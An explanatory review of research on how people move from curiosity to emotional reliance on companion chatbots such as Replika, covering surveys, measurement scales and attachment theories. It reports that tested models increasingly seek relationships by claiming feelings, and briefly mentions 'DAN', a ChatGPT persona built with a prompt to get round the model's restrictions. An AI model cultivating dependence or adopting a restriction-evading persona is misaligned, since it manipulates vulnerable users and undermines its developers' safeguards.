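# From curiosity to emotional reliance: how people come to depend on companion chatbots such as Replika

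## What is a companion chatbot, and what counts as emotional reliance on one?

A companion chatbot is a program designed or sold mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. The user types or speaks, the program answers as a character, and the conversation can continue for years. Replika is one of the oldest still in use. Another well-known one is Character.AI, where people talk to characters that other users have written. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built for tasks like writing, programming and planning, but some people talk to them for company too.

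Many people first use a companion chatbot out of curiosity or to get work done, and some later turn to it for comfort. This change is hard to describe, partly because researchers use "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" for very different experiences.

### How Replika began

Eugenia Kuyda, a former journalist from Moscow, ran Luka, a San Francisco start-up whose app recommended restaurants by chat. In November 2015 her close friend Roman Mazurenko died after a car hit him. Kuyda gathered thousands of text messages that Mazurenko had sent to friends, and Luka's engineers used them to train a chatbot that wrote somewhat like him. Luka released the chatbot to the public in 2016. Many users seemed more interested in telling it about themselves than in hearing from Mazurenko.

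Luka released Replika to the public in November 2017. The name described the original plan: the app would ask its user questions, day after day, and build up a copy of that person. What users mostly wanted was somebody to talk to, and Luka followed them. Over the next few years the copy became a separate character with its own name and face, which the user could set up as a friend or a mentor or, on a paid plan, a romantic partner. (Luka removed erotic roleplay early in 2023, to the dismay of many subscribers.)

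*Chatbots as social companions* (2023) gives an estimate of seven million Replika users in 2020. By August 2024, Kuyda was giving a total of more than 30 million. Such totals come from the company and count registrations, so someone who opened the app once in 2018 counts as much as someone who talks to it every night. Researchers have also searched posts on Replika's Reddit forum for accounts of what users feel. The forum had about 60,000 members in early 2023, but people who join a forum about their chatbot are probably not typical of those who downloaded it.

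### How a chatbot produces warm, personal replies

Bots that offer a relationship have existed for decades, but according to Scientific American all the main ones now run on large language models. As of 2023, Replika used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 adapted for conversation. A language model extends a text by repeatedly estimating which word or word fragment is likely to come next and adding one. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of human writing, which includes a great deal of consolation, gossip and flirtation. Because people respond to messages such as "my father died on Tuesday" with condolences, the model is likely to do so too.

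The developers then train the model further on people's judgements of its answers, which makes it more likely to give the kinds of reply people like. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that these judgements typically come from brief, isolated exchanges. People, however, go on to use the finished product for months.

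Two additions turn the model into a particular character. One is a persona, a written description of the character (a name, a temperament, a relationship to the user). The software places this description before the conversation, so the model continues the text as that character would. Users can usually adjust some of the persona for free or pick a ready-made personality, and some apps sell extras for $10 to $20 a month.

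Stored memory addresses a different limitation. A language model by itself retains nothing between chats, so the software saves details from earlier conversations, such as a sister's name or a job interview on Thursday, and inserts them into the text that the model processes before answering. On Friday, the reply can then include a question about the interview. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue in *The User-In-Context Framework* that a user at the five-hundredth exchange is therefore responding to a meaningfully different chatbot from the one at the tenth, and that the user's own messages helped to change it.

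### Why the line between companions and assistants has blurred

These features are not unique to companion chatbots. ChatGPT also runs on a language model with stored memory, and large providers now let users choose between a friendly tone and a businesslike one. Companions differ mostly in purpose and presentation. A companion app introduces a character who acts pleased to see the user, while an assistant shows an empty text box and an offer of help.

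Many people also use general-purpose assistants for companionship or emotional support. Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults about using AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. Among those who had done so in the past year, 68% had used a general-purpose product and 5% had used one designed for companionship. General-purpose assistants have also come to behave more like companions. The same team tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, which invites a bond with the user, such as claiming feelings or telling a "personal" story. Scores rose by roughly one point a year on a ten-point scale. Another language model scored a single reply to each prompt, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than its exact size.

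Users' experiences overlap as well. The interviewees in *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), which covers both Replika and ChatGPT, formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities. Still, the two kinds of product don't seem interchangeable yet. In one comparison described by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than any human relationship except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant rated it below their human relationships. Some of that gap must come from who signs up, since people who want closeness are more likely to install Replika.

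### Reliance, attachment, dependence and problematic use

Daniel, a hypothetical nurse, moves to a new city and uses an assistant chatbot to plan meals and draft emails, which is practical use. After a bad shift he types out what happened and feels better, and soon he does this most evenings. This is now *emotional reliance*, which means regularly turning to a chatbot to manage one's feelings or meet a need for closeness. The term does not imply harm, and calling a sister every evening for the same reasons would also be reliance.

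Some months later, Daniel looks forward to the chats for their own sake and misses them on a weekend without a signal. He now has an *attachment*, a bond he feels with the chatbot. If an outage on the night of a bad shift leaves him distraught, or convinced that he can't face the next day, his reliance has become *emotional dependence*. His reaction to losing access is what makes it dependence, regardless of how many hours he spends chatting.

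*Problematic use* is use that a person struggles to control and that harms other parts of their life. Daniel resolves to stop at midnight but is still typing at three. He turns up late for work. He knows he has let his friends' messages pile up, but he keeps chatting with the bot.

People don't necessarily go through these states in that order, or go through all of them. A widower may be attached to a companion for years without it disrupting his sleep. A student who can't stop generating fantasy adventures, with new characters each night, may have serious trouble controlling their use but no bond with any character.

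### How researchers measure them

Researchers almost always measure reliance by questionnaire, asking people how far they agree with a series of statements. Emotional reliance is the easiest kind to put into words. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) quotes one statement from a 15-item AI Attachment Scale: "I sometimes find myself turning to AI when I need someone to talk to". Kirk and colleagues defined reliance more broadly, to include wanting to bring a problem to the AI before the next session, following its advice, and using facts it had supplied. Only the wish to talk is clearly emotional, because a person could also follow a chatbot's advice about something practical, such as a boiler.

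The same team mainly measured attachment by separation distress, meaning how sad participants felt each week when their conversations ended. This resembles something attachment theorists care about, but other instruments fit less well. The AI Attachment Scale has items on closeness and company, but it also includes "I try to treat AI respectfully", which a polite person might endorse without being attached to an AI.

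Waseda University's *Attachment Theory* (2025) takes another approach, introducing the Experiences in Human–AI Relationships Scale, a self-report measure of attachment anxiety and avoidance towards AI. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) includes two of its items: "I often want the AI to express intimacy and commitment to me" for anxiety, and "I prefer to keep distance from the AI" for avoidance. Scores on such items describe a person's style of relating to a chatbot but don't establish that a bond exists.

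Some questionnaire items labelled "dependency" don't measure dependence in the strict sense. The LLM-D12, a 12-item questionnaire, separates "instrumental" from "relationship" dependency. In the English version in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026), people rate each statement from 1 to 6, and the instrumental half includes "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions". The relationship items in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) include "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone". Daniel could have agreed with that in his first month. It describes a benefit of reliance, not what would happen if the chatbot disappeared. The item about decisions is closer to dependence in the strict sense, but it isn't about feelings.

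Borrowed scales raise a similar worry. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults' perceptions of AI dependence, combines an Affective Dependence Scale with existing measures of AI dependence, problematic ChatGPT use and generative AI addiction. It dropped overlapping items and added the word "chatbot" after "AI", but otherwise kept the original wording. The overlap suggests that these concepts are hard to separate in a questionnaire.

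Problematic use is the easiest to ask about clearly, because people can report loss of control fairly directly. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a scale that includes an item on trying and failing to cut back. Better-designed studies measure problematic use separately from dependence. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) used one questionnaire for dependence in all three waves of the study and another for problematic use in the last, so that the analysis could treat them as two variables.

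### The dispute over "attachment" and "addiction"

Onour Impram and Attila Szabo led a critical review of this literature, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026. Their team compared strict psychological definitions with what 12 original studies of robots and chatbots had measured, according to *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026). The team accepts that people form personally meaningful connections with these machines, but doesn't think the studies show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

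Their criteria for attachment come from classic attachment theory, which began with infants and their carers. A bond has to meet four: the person wants to stay close to the figure, turns to it as a safe haven in distress, uses it as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated from it. Daniel missing the chatbot over a weekend would count towards the last of these. To show that it is a secure base, a researcher would need evidence that, for example, Daniel joined a climbing club *because* he knew he could talk it over with the chatbot afterwards, and few questionnaires measure that.

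Companion chatbot use counts as addiction when people lose control over it, neglect other priorities for it, or continue despite conflict and real harm. Regular use for reassurance or to lift one's mood doesn't qualify by itself.

One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika and found that 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. This is good evidence that students felt supported, but it falls short of this standard because it doesn't address most of the four functions. Mitchell and Jeon made a similar complaint earlier in *Exploring Emotional Connections*, a review of 30 studies of attachment between people and robots, where they argued that such work rarely rests on established attachment theory.

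The review describes its set of 12 studies as non-exhaustive, the original records of its database search did not survive, and two of the studies were preprints. Some of the studies concern robots rather than chatbots, so fewer than 12 bear on anything like Replika. The studies' failure so far to show attachment doesn't mean that the bonds are something less.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues that AI companions already show all four markers of attachment and, in Harvard's account, "even arguably exceed human partners in certain respects", because they are always available, steadily affirming and unlikely to reject anyone. Those are good reasons to expect attachment, but the closeness ratings from Replika users are weaker support than they look, since a person can feel close to a friend who is neither a safe haven nor a secure base. More direct evidence comes from a 2022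 study in which Xie and Pentina applied attachment theory to Replika users. They concluded, according to a summary by Fabes and colleagues, that people in distress and isolation could form attachment bonds when the chatbot gave them emotional support and psychological security.

Others keep the word "attachment" but change its meaning, and they disagree about whether the bond is reciprocal. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) defines it as one-way. *What is Digital Attachment?* proposes a new construct, distinct from both addiction and one-sided ties to media figures, and lists "reciprocal responsiveness" among its four dimensions. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, avoid some of this disagreement by asking what chatbot bonds have in common with close relationships generally. They find overlap in mutual influence, frequent and varied conversation,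 and replies that people perceive as supportive. By contrast, Petrova (2025), in *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots*, reports a study in which the bond rested more on habit and trust than on deep emotional connection.

Karen Shen, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia (UBC), and colleagues examined hundreds of users' experiences with AI chatbots and presented their work at a 2026 conference on human-computer interaction. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) says that some people are developing addictive patterns of use that affect their daily lives. Neuroscience News' *The Rise of AI Chatbot Addiction* says the team matched users' experiences to six standard components of behavioural addiction, including conflict (damage to relationships or work) and relapse (failed attempts to quit).

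This evidence of disrupted work and failed attempts to stop is the kind that Impram and Szabo's criteria require. It strongly suggests that some people lose control of their chatbot use. It can't show how many do, or whether they have a distinct disorder or are using chatbots heavily because of an existing problem, such as depression. There is no official diagnosis, as *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes in its survey of the field, so researchers who want one adapt the criteria for gaming, internet use or other behavioural addictions.

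Kirk and colleagues use the word "dependence" but draw only a limited comparison with severe dependency, in which people pursue something despite harm to their health or livelihood, and a larger dose typically makes the dependency stronger. Their month-long trial found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health from regular chats, and the most intensely relationship-seeking version of the chatbot put people off. They suggest that displacement is a better model for the general population, meaning that heavy use crowds out healthier activities, but they leave open that vulnerable users may come to more direct harm.

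## Why do people first try a companion chatbot?

Replika users most often say they first opened the app out of curiosity. The best early evidence is a survey of a few dozen people, and most newer surveys ask why people use chatbots now, which may not be why they started. Some people may also be both curious and lonely but mention only curiosity because it is easier to admit.

### What Replika users said in 2019

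Ta-Johnson, Boatfield and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, recruited 66 Replika users through Facebook, Reddit and other social media in the spring and summer of 2019. Slightly more than half were men, nearly two thirds were single, and the average age was about 33. The team asked them an open question, "Why did you decide to try Replika?", and sorted 59 of the replies into themes. (They report leaving out five, which should have left 61, so the percentages could be off by a point or two.)

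| Reason for trying Replika | Answers (of 59) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General interest, curiosity or boredom | 27 | 46% |
| Interest in artificial intelligence | 19 | 32% |
| Word of mouth | 14 | 24% |
| Loneliness | 14 | 24% |
| Mental health | 5 | 8% |
| Companionship | 4 | 7% |
| Self-improvement | 4 | 7% |
| Physical health | 4 | 7% |

One answer could count under several reasons, so someone who wrote that they lived alone and had always liked chatbots would appear under both loneliness and interest in AI. The counts add up to 91, or about one and a half reasons per person, but the published figures don't show which reasons people gave together.

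Still, more people in the table were curious or bored (27) than wanted company (at most 22). The second figure assumes no overlap between those who mentioned loneliness, companionship and physical health. It includes the four who mentioned physical health because illness or disability kept them from getting out, which left them short of company. If mental health and self-improvement are added, the total with a personal need could be as many as 31, so they may outnumber the curious or bored, depending on how many people gave more than one of these reasons.

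The replies are short and mostly unremarkable. A 48-year-old woman had read about the technology online. A 30-year-old man wanted to find out whether chatting with it was like talking to another person. Answers about loneliness often describe a particular situation, such as that of a young man who was alone in a hospital. Only one respondent wanted to vent to something that wouldn't judge them, and nobody reported trying it for advice. Ta-Johnson and colleagues suggest that people may have discovered those uses only after chatting for a while.

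Word of mouth is an odd item on this list because it is how people heard of Replika, not what they hoped to get from it. One 23-year-old woman, for example, tried it because her husband used it.

The team accepted anyone who used Replika, whether or not they considered it a friend, so the result is more useful than one from committed users alone, although Norwegian interviews with people who had befriended their Replika also found curiosity at the start. But the sample left out people who tried the app briefly and deleted it. They were presumably less lonely on average, or at least less helped by the app, so curiosity may be even more common among everyone who ever opened Replika. On the other hand, people who joined a chatbot forum in 2019 were probably keener on AI than most. Smith and colleagues warn that most studies of companion chatbots have this problem because they rely on small convenience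 samples or current users who volunteer.

### Does curiosity still lead?

In 2019 a chatbot that could keep up a conversation was a novelty. By the spring of 2025, 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, according to *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a nationally representative survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17. Robb and Mann wrote the report for Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media for young people, and they counted ChatGPT or Claude as a companion when a teenager used it as one.

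The 758 users in the sample could pick up to three answers to the question "Why do you use AI companions?" The most common was entertainment (30%), followed by curiosity about the technology (28%), advice (18%), constant availability (17%) and the absence of judgement (14%). Feeling less lonely was among the three least popular of the listed reasons, each chosen by between 6% and 9% of users. In Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025), Robb also gives entertainment and curiosity as the main reasons. Common Sense Media argues that nobody under 18 should use these products, so it had no obvious motive to play down loneliness.

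The wording of the question matters, though. A girl in her second year of chatting with the same character may have started for a reason that no longer applies. The loneliness option, "It helps me feel less lonely", describes a benefit, so a boy who tried a companion because he was lonely, and felt just as lonely afterwards, couldn't honestly tick it. The survey therefore probably undercounts loneliness as a reason for starting, but the true figure would have to be several times higher to match curiosity. Nearly three quarters of the age group have tried a companion, so most of them probably had fairly ordinary reasons.

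Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) also includes younger children, but it covers all kinds of AI. Of the children aged 9 to 17 who used AI in March 2026, 89% used it for fun, 85% used it for schoolwork, and 37% had used it to discuss feelings or personal problems. This last use was more common among children who felt lonely often or sometimes (45%) than among those who hardly ever or never did (31%).

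People may start using a general-purpose assistant as a companion without ever deciding to try one. A child who already has ChatGPT open for homework can just type something else. According to Ta-Johnson and colleagues, a 2017 study by Brandtzaeg and Følstad found that people used chatbots mainly for productivity, and less for entertainment, social connection or curiosity, but it didn't separate social chatbots from those built for tasks. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed posts from a Reddit community about AI partners and found that 6.6% described a relationship that grew out of a productive task, compared with 1.5% for curiosity and 1.2% for deliberately seeking relief from loneliness.

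Personal needs are more prominent among people who went on to have an AI romance. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in one. Several were lonely when they started, and others were under exam pressure, on bad terms with their families or keen to act out a fantasy. One student's relationship began when she told a Replika that she was about to fail a maths exam and that her life was ruined. But the researchers recruited only people who had formed a romance, so the study excluded those who tried a chatbot briefly and left.

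A similar caution applies to *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), which draws on Reddit posts about Character.AI. Social fulfilment, meaning a friendship, romance or family tie that the user may not be able to have in real life, made up 36% of the motives identified. Immersive fan work, in which people enter the world of a story they like, made up 20%. The researchers inferred these motives from what people happened to post, and they were studying why users talk to particular characters rather than why they first installed the app. Someone might install it out of curiosity and then choose a character out of loneliness.

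Curiosity is still one of the most common reasons people give, but entertainment is now equally common, at least among American teenagers. These studies can't be used to measure a decline in curiosity, because none of them repeated the 2019 question with a comparable group. The subject of people's curiosity may have changed more than its strength. Almost a third of the 2019 respondents were interested in artificial intelligence itself, whereas some of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees were interested in a character.

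### How people hear about companion chatbots

The 2019 Replika users found the app through news articles, YouTube reviews, internet searches, friends and family. Many people now discover companion chatbots through short videos. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees, a 24-year-old man, became curious when he watched the YouTuber Brittany Broski talk to a Character.AI version of the US president. By the time of the interview, he was in a relationship with a chatbot on a different app, CrushOn AI. A 21-year-old woman saw a TikTok video of a girl chatting with a video-game character, found it funny and decided to try it. At first she chatted for about two hours at a time, and later from the moment she woke up until she fell asleep.

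Both of them had seen somebody else's conversation, which advertises a chatbot more effectively than a product description does. The viewer can see what the chatbot writes and imagine their own half of the exchange. Another interviewee said the TikTok video that led her to Character.AI wasn't like a normal advertisement, because it came from a user showing her own chat.

Something similar happened in China on a larger scale. Early in 2024, a creator known as Lisa began posting on the social platform rednote about her relationship with "DAN", a ChatGPT persona that users create with a prompt designed to get round the model's restrictions. Her posts drew more than ten million views. In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people with AI partners, recruited mainly through rednote. Participants came to AI partners mainly through trends and recommendations,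 including influencers, advertisements and promotions. A group recruited on social media will contain many people who heard about AI romance there, so the finding is weak evidence of how common that route is elsewhere.

Many of the women who described their Replika partners to one reporter in 2023 had created them out of curiosity, and the chatbot's steady affection quickly won them over. Others may come to a chatbot through a toy, since one toymaker in the Character.AI posts sells plush toys that come with their own chatbot characters.

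How people discover a chatbot is different from why they try it. Millions of people saw those videos, but only some of them installed anything. Seeing a video can explain when a person tried a chatbot, but not why that person did and another viewer didn't. The interviewee who found Character.AI through a user's TikTok had also just broken up with her boyfriend. If a survey had asked how she came to try it, she could have truthfully answered "I saw it on TikTok" without mentioning the breakup.

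### Why "I was curious" is hard to interpret

Almost all of these answers come from memory. At least one of the 2019 respondents had signed up before Replika's test version came out, so she was recalling a decision from around two years earlier. For *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions*, Liu, Lo and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten Chinese users about how they had started using a companion app, when each had already used one continuously for at least six months.

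People who are asked later why they first tried a chatbot already know how things turned out, and this could distort their memories. A man who is now fond of his chatbot might remember a casual beginning, since few people like to think they went looking for affection from an app. Or he might decide that he must have been lonely, because that would explain what came next. People's descriptions of the relationship do change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, asked Character.AI users to describe it in a few keywords, then asked again about a year later. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Their memories of how they started have probably changed too.

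Embarrassment about seeming lonely probably makes people more likely to say they first tried a chatbot out of curiosity. The woman who found Character.AI through the video-game clip felt ashamed when she later read comments claiming that people like her use AI because nobody loves them. Another of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees thought the worst part of his relationship was having to keep it secret. Several people who spoke to Pang and colleagues were relieved that they didn't have to defend themselves to the researchers, who knew the community from the inside, whereas sceptical outsiders would ask, "Weren't you too lonely when you started chatting with AI?"

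The curious answers may still be true. Ta-Johnson and colleagues ran an anonymous survey, which removes some of the pressure, and almost a quarter of their respondents mentioned loneliness. But how much companionship people report depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,131 Character.AI users to choose their main use from a list that included productivity, entertainment, a social or relational use, and curiosity. Only 11.8% chose the social option, but 51% of the same users chose words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords.

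Some of that gap comes from how the questions were asked, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that people hide or overlook their social motives. A person who used the app mostly for fun and partly for company had to choose one or the other. The keyword question offered "friend, system, partner, tool" as examples, and some people will have copied one. The true share is probably somewhere between the two figures. But even the true share wouldn't show why people started, because the study included only those who had used Character.AI for more than a month.

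### How a study could separate curiosity from loneliness

Researchers should ask people why they are trying a companion chatbot on the day they sign up, ideally before the first conversation, when they have no relationship to explain or defend. People should rate each reason separately instead of choosing a main one, since someone may come for both curiosity and company. Zhang and colleagues switched to separate ratings in their follow-up. Researchers should also ask separately how people heard about the chatbot.

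Researchers should also ask about loneliness separately, in questions that don't mention chatbots. New users could fill in a standard loneliness scale and report any recent breakup, illness or house move, without having to give it as their reason for trying a chatbot. Researchers could then compare them with people of the same age who saw the same videos but didn't install anything. If the users who say they were curious are much lonelier than the people in that group, curiosity is at most part of the explanation. Researchers can largely accept curiosity as the reason if those users are no lonelier.

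A list experiment could estimate how many people are too embarrassed to say that they tried a companion chatbot because they were lonely. Half the new users, chosen at random, see four harmless reasons for trying the app, such as having seen a video or having a friend who uses it. The other half see the same four plus "I was lonely". Everyone reports only *how many* of the reasons apply to them, so nobody has to reveal which ones. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.2, the difference of 0.4 means that about 40% of new users count loneliness among their reasons. If only 25% say so when asked directly, a fair estimate is that another 15% conceal it. The method needs a large sample, and it can't identify which individuals were lonely.

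The same people should then answer again after a month and after a year, including those who have deleted the app. Comparing their later answers with their first-day answers would show how much their memories change, and whether they change more in people who have grown attached. Zhang and colleagues call for more frequent measurement of this kind because two surveys a year apart miss most of what happens in between.

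In practice, it is hard to study why people first try a companion chatbot because only the companies see everyone who signs up. Researchers who recruit through Reddit or a survey panel usually reach users weeks or years later. They could instead start with several thousand people who have never used a companion chatbot, measure their loneliness, and check every week or two whether any of them has tried one. This would be slow and expensive, but it would record people's circumstances before their first chat instead of relying on how they explain it afterward.

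## How does a curious first chat with Replika become a close relationship?

Most people who have grown close to Replika say it happened gradually. They told it something slightly personal, liked the reply, and later told it things they would tell very few people. Some researchers compare this to human friendship, which deepens as friends confide in each other. Others think the attachment depends on the user being distressed and having nobody else to turn to. Both groups have mostly interviewed people who did become attached, so their work shows how attachment can develop but not how often it does.

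### Growing close by confiding

The psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published social penetration theory in 1973 to explain how strangers become friends or partners. It centres on *self-disclosure*, which means telling someone personal facts, feelings or secrets. *Connect With Me*, a study of regular chatbot use, explains that disclosure varies in breadth (how many topics people discuss) and depth (how intimate the discussion gets). If two colleagues talk about football, films and the canteen, their conversation has some breadth but little depth. It gets deeper when one of them mentions that his marriage is failing.

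Whether he says more depends on how that goes. He may get sympathy and feel relieved, but he may also feel embarrassed or worry that the colleague will repeat the story. As long as the rewards outweigh the drawbacks, and he expects them to keep doing so, he will probably confide more and the two will grow closer. If the colleague laughs, he will go back to talking about football.

Friends normally confide in each other. *Getting acquainted*, an article on how children form relationships with robots, says that confiding makes a person vulnerable, and that a partner balances this by confiding something in return. For example, someone who hears about a colleague's divorce might mention his own.

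### What 18 Replika friends remembered

Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues (2021) applied this theory to Replika in *My Chatbot Companion*. They interviewed 18 users who had made friends with the chatbot. The researchers described an exploratory, an affective and a stable stage in these relationships.

In the exploratory stage, the relationship was superficial and users were mainly curious. But Smith and colleagues note in their review that almost all the interviewees recalled using Replika extensively at the beginning.

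Growing trust moved users into the affective stage, where they explored their feelings with Replika and confided in it more. It helped that the chatbot seemed accepting, understanding and non-judgmental. Skjuve and colleagues argue that this trust has a practical basis as well as an emotional one. For example, a woman might feel sure that Replika won't mock her but still wonder who at the company can read the chat. Chiu and Foote (2026) report that 15 users of Replika, Character.AI and similar apps felt safe enough to confide because the chatbots were always available and didn't judge them, but held some things back because they didn't fully trust the companies.

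This emotional stage began quickly, which makes sense if confiding in a chatbot seems low-risk. It can take months to find out whether a new friend gossips, whereas Replika isn't in contact with anyone the user knows.

It is less clear why people move into the stable stage. They may have said most of what they wanted to say. Some talked to Replika less often by then, but the relationship still mattered to them, so usage is a poor measure of closeness. A user whose chats drop from two hours a day to ten minutes may be losing interest or may have settled into something like an old friendship.

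The interviewees generally found the relationship rewarding and thought it had improved their wellbeing, although some felt stigma about it. "Without Replika, I would never have made it through", one user said, according to SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute where Skjuve worked.

All 18 were looking back on a friendship that had succeeded, so the path probably looks smoother than it is.

### Following new users for 12 weeks

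The same researchers then interviewed 25 people who had only recently started using Replika, following them over 12 weeks for *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* (2022). Relationships formed gradually and mostly as social penetration theory predicts, but people varied a lot in how soon they began to confide and in how the relationship developed after that.

This process is slower and less orderly than the one described in 2021. Memory probably explains part of the difference, since people may forget a dull first two weeks. The earlier sample may also have included more people who liked Replika immediately.

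Users grew closer to Replika mainly because it could take part in many kinds of interaction, which gave them more than one reason to come back, and because it met deeper needs, especially for social contact and self-reflection. Both are rewards in the theory's terms.

Technical faults and unpredictable events held some relationships back and ended others. The faults may have resembled those described in *My AI Friend* (Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad, 2022), which reports interviews with 19 people from the same pool of participants who regarded Replika as a friend. Nearly all of them mentioned how unlike a person it was, often because it forgot earlier conversations or couldn't follow certain subjects.

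A bad reply probably does the most damage just after someone has confided something painful. In one of the chats that users donated to researchers, a man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it responded by asking for his name. He was furious and told it to pretend to be human for once. But he stayed and asked for practical advice, and the next answers were more useful.

For *A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human-Chatbot Relationships* (2023), the team surveyed 28 new users every two weeks for 12 weeks. The users talked with the chatbot about everything from emotional problems to daily chores, although the range of topics sometimes narrowed as the relationship matured. Some found conversations about their day, or even fantasy play, personal or intimate. This is easy to understand in someone who lives alone and has nobody else to tell about such things. Because ordinary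 talk can feel intimate, researchers can't measure intimacy just by counting the secrets in a transcript.

Depth developed in at least four ways, depending on the rewards and costs that people perceived. This is only limited support for the theory, because any outcome can be explained afterwards by high rewards if the user confided more or high costs if the user stopped. Testing the theory requires measuring rewards and costs before seeing what the person does next.

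Skjuve's doctoral thesis, *A Qualitative Exploration of Human–Chatbot Relationship Development* (2025), shows that the two 12-week studies also drew on overlapping samples. In effect, the researchers questioned one group of volunteers in several ways across these studies and the friendship interviews.

An earlier study by Croes and Antheunis found the opposite. They recruited people with almost no experience of chatbots and had them talk repeatedly to Mitsuku, an older social chatbot. Every measure of the relationship declined, and they concluded that people can't become friends with a chatbot. Mitsuku was less capable than Replika, and its users hadn't chosen to talk to it, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered more. If it was the lack of choice, then conversation alone isn't enough, and people may need to want something from the chatbot before they begin exchanging confidences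 with it.

### A safe haven in distress

Attachment theory may explain what users want from a chatbot. When a child feels threatened, it looks for its carer, cries or clings until the carer responds, and then feels safe enough to play again. Adults do something similar with friends and partners. Xie and Pentina (2022), in *Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots*, argue that a chatbot can take on the carer's role.

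In this account, a person going through a breakup, an illness or months of isolation wants comfort, and nobody suitable is available. Replika is available, and if its reply is comforting, they learn to expect comfort from it and return the next time they feel bad. Attachment theorists call such expectations an *internal working model*. It includes beliefs about oneself ("I can't cope with this alone") and about the other party ("she always answers"), and people revise it after each encounter. With enough good experiences, the chatbot becomes a safe haven.

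Xie and Pentina based this on interviews with 14 users during the Covid-19 pandemic. Most said they had downloaded Replika because they were lonely and needed someone to talk to. One lived in the Austrian countryside, 15 kilometres from the nearest city. Another worked opposite shifts to his wife and talked to the chatbot when he would otherwise have talked to her. In the 2019 survey, more people mentioned curiosity than loneliness, but lockdowns could easily explain the difference.

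Nine of the 14 said they felt some closeness or attachment. Four of them described a deep attachment or even addiction, and the other five described a "connection". Many took everyday worries to Replika, and some talked to it every night before going to sleep. Those who felt close to it expected to miss it or be very sad if they had to stop using it.

The evidence that Replika serves as a safe haven is fairly good. There is less evidence that it serves as a secure base, although a few people said it had encouraged them to try new things or be more open with their friends. The evidence of separation distress is also limited, because it mostly consists of people's predictions about how they would feel without Replika.

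Xie and Pentina messaged 42 active members of a Replika forum, and 12 agreed to take part. They don't explain where the other two of their 14 respondents came from. The last two people listed are a student and a professor in the United States, so they may be the researchers, who tried the app and interviewed themselves. More importantly, Xie and Pentina chose attachment theory after reading the interviews, because it seemed to fit. That is a normal way to develop an explanation, but the same interviews can't also test it.

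### One user's route from testing to romance

One of the 14 described the whole process. They started out wanting only to test how the AI worked. It seemed pretty good, so they tried role-playing with it, including kissing. Then they told it about their ex. That helped, they "got really close to her [the chatbot]", and they began to think it might also help with their anxiety.

The beginning matches the exploratory stage. The user had a question about the software and little to lose. The role-play was slightly riskier, because a bad response would have been embarrassing, but the user could still dismiss it as a game. The ex was a real and painful subject, and the chatbot's helpful reply seems to have been the turning point. By the end, the user was considering turning to the chatbot for help with an ongoing problem, which is close to emotional reliance. The account doesn't show whether the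 relationship became stable.

Social penetration theory explains the order of events well. The user took each step after the previous one had gone well, and each was more personal than the last. But the ex and the anxiety suggest that this user may have been unhappy from the start. Xie and Pentina could reasonably say that the user was distressed all along and that testing the AI was just an outlet. The user's own explanation, that they "just first wanted to test out" the AI, can't settle this, for the same reasons that "I was curious" is hard to interpret.

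### Where the two theories disagree

Although the two theories differ on other points, both predict that a kind reply to a painful confession will bring people closer, so examples of this don't support one over the other.

| Question | Social penetration theory | Attachment theory |
|---|---|---|
| Who becomes close to a chatbot? | Anyone who confides in it and finds that rewarding, including people with plenty of friends | Mainly people in distress who have nobody suitable to turn to |
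| What has to happen first? | Increasingly personal disclosure | Distress that the chatbot relieves |
| What could end the bond even if the chatbot stays the same? | Conversations become less rewarding, for example because the user has run out of things to say | The distress passes, or other people become available |

Xie and Pentina interviewed one man whose case fits attachment theory better than social penetration theory. He had felt intimate with his Replika during the pandemic, but became indifferent and rude to it once social distancing rules were relaxed. He could see people again, and its replies now seemed "annoying" by comparison, though the chatbot hadn't necessarily got worse. A defender of social penetration theory could answer that the rewards had fallen relative to the alternatives, but that again explains the result only afterwards.

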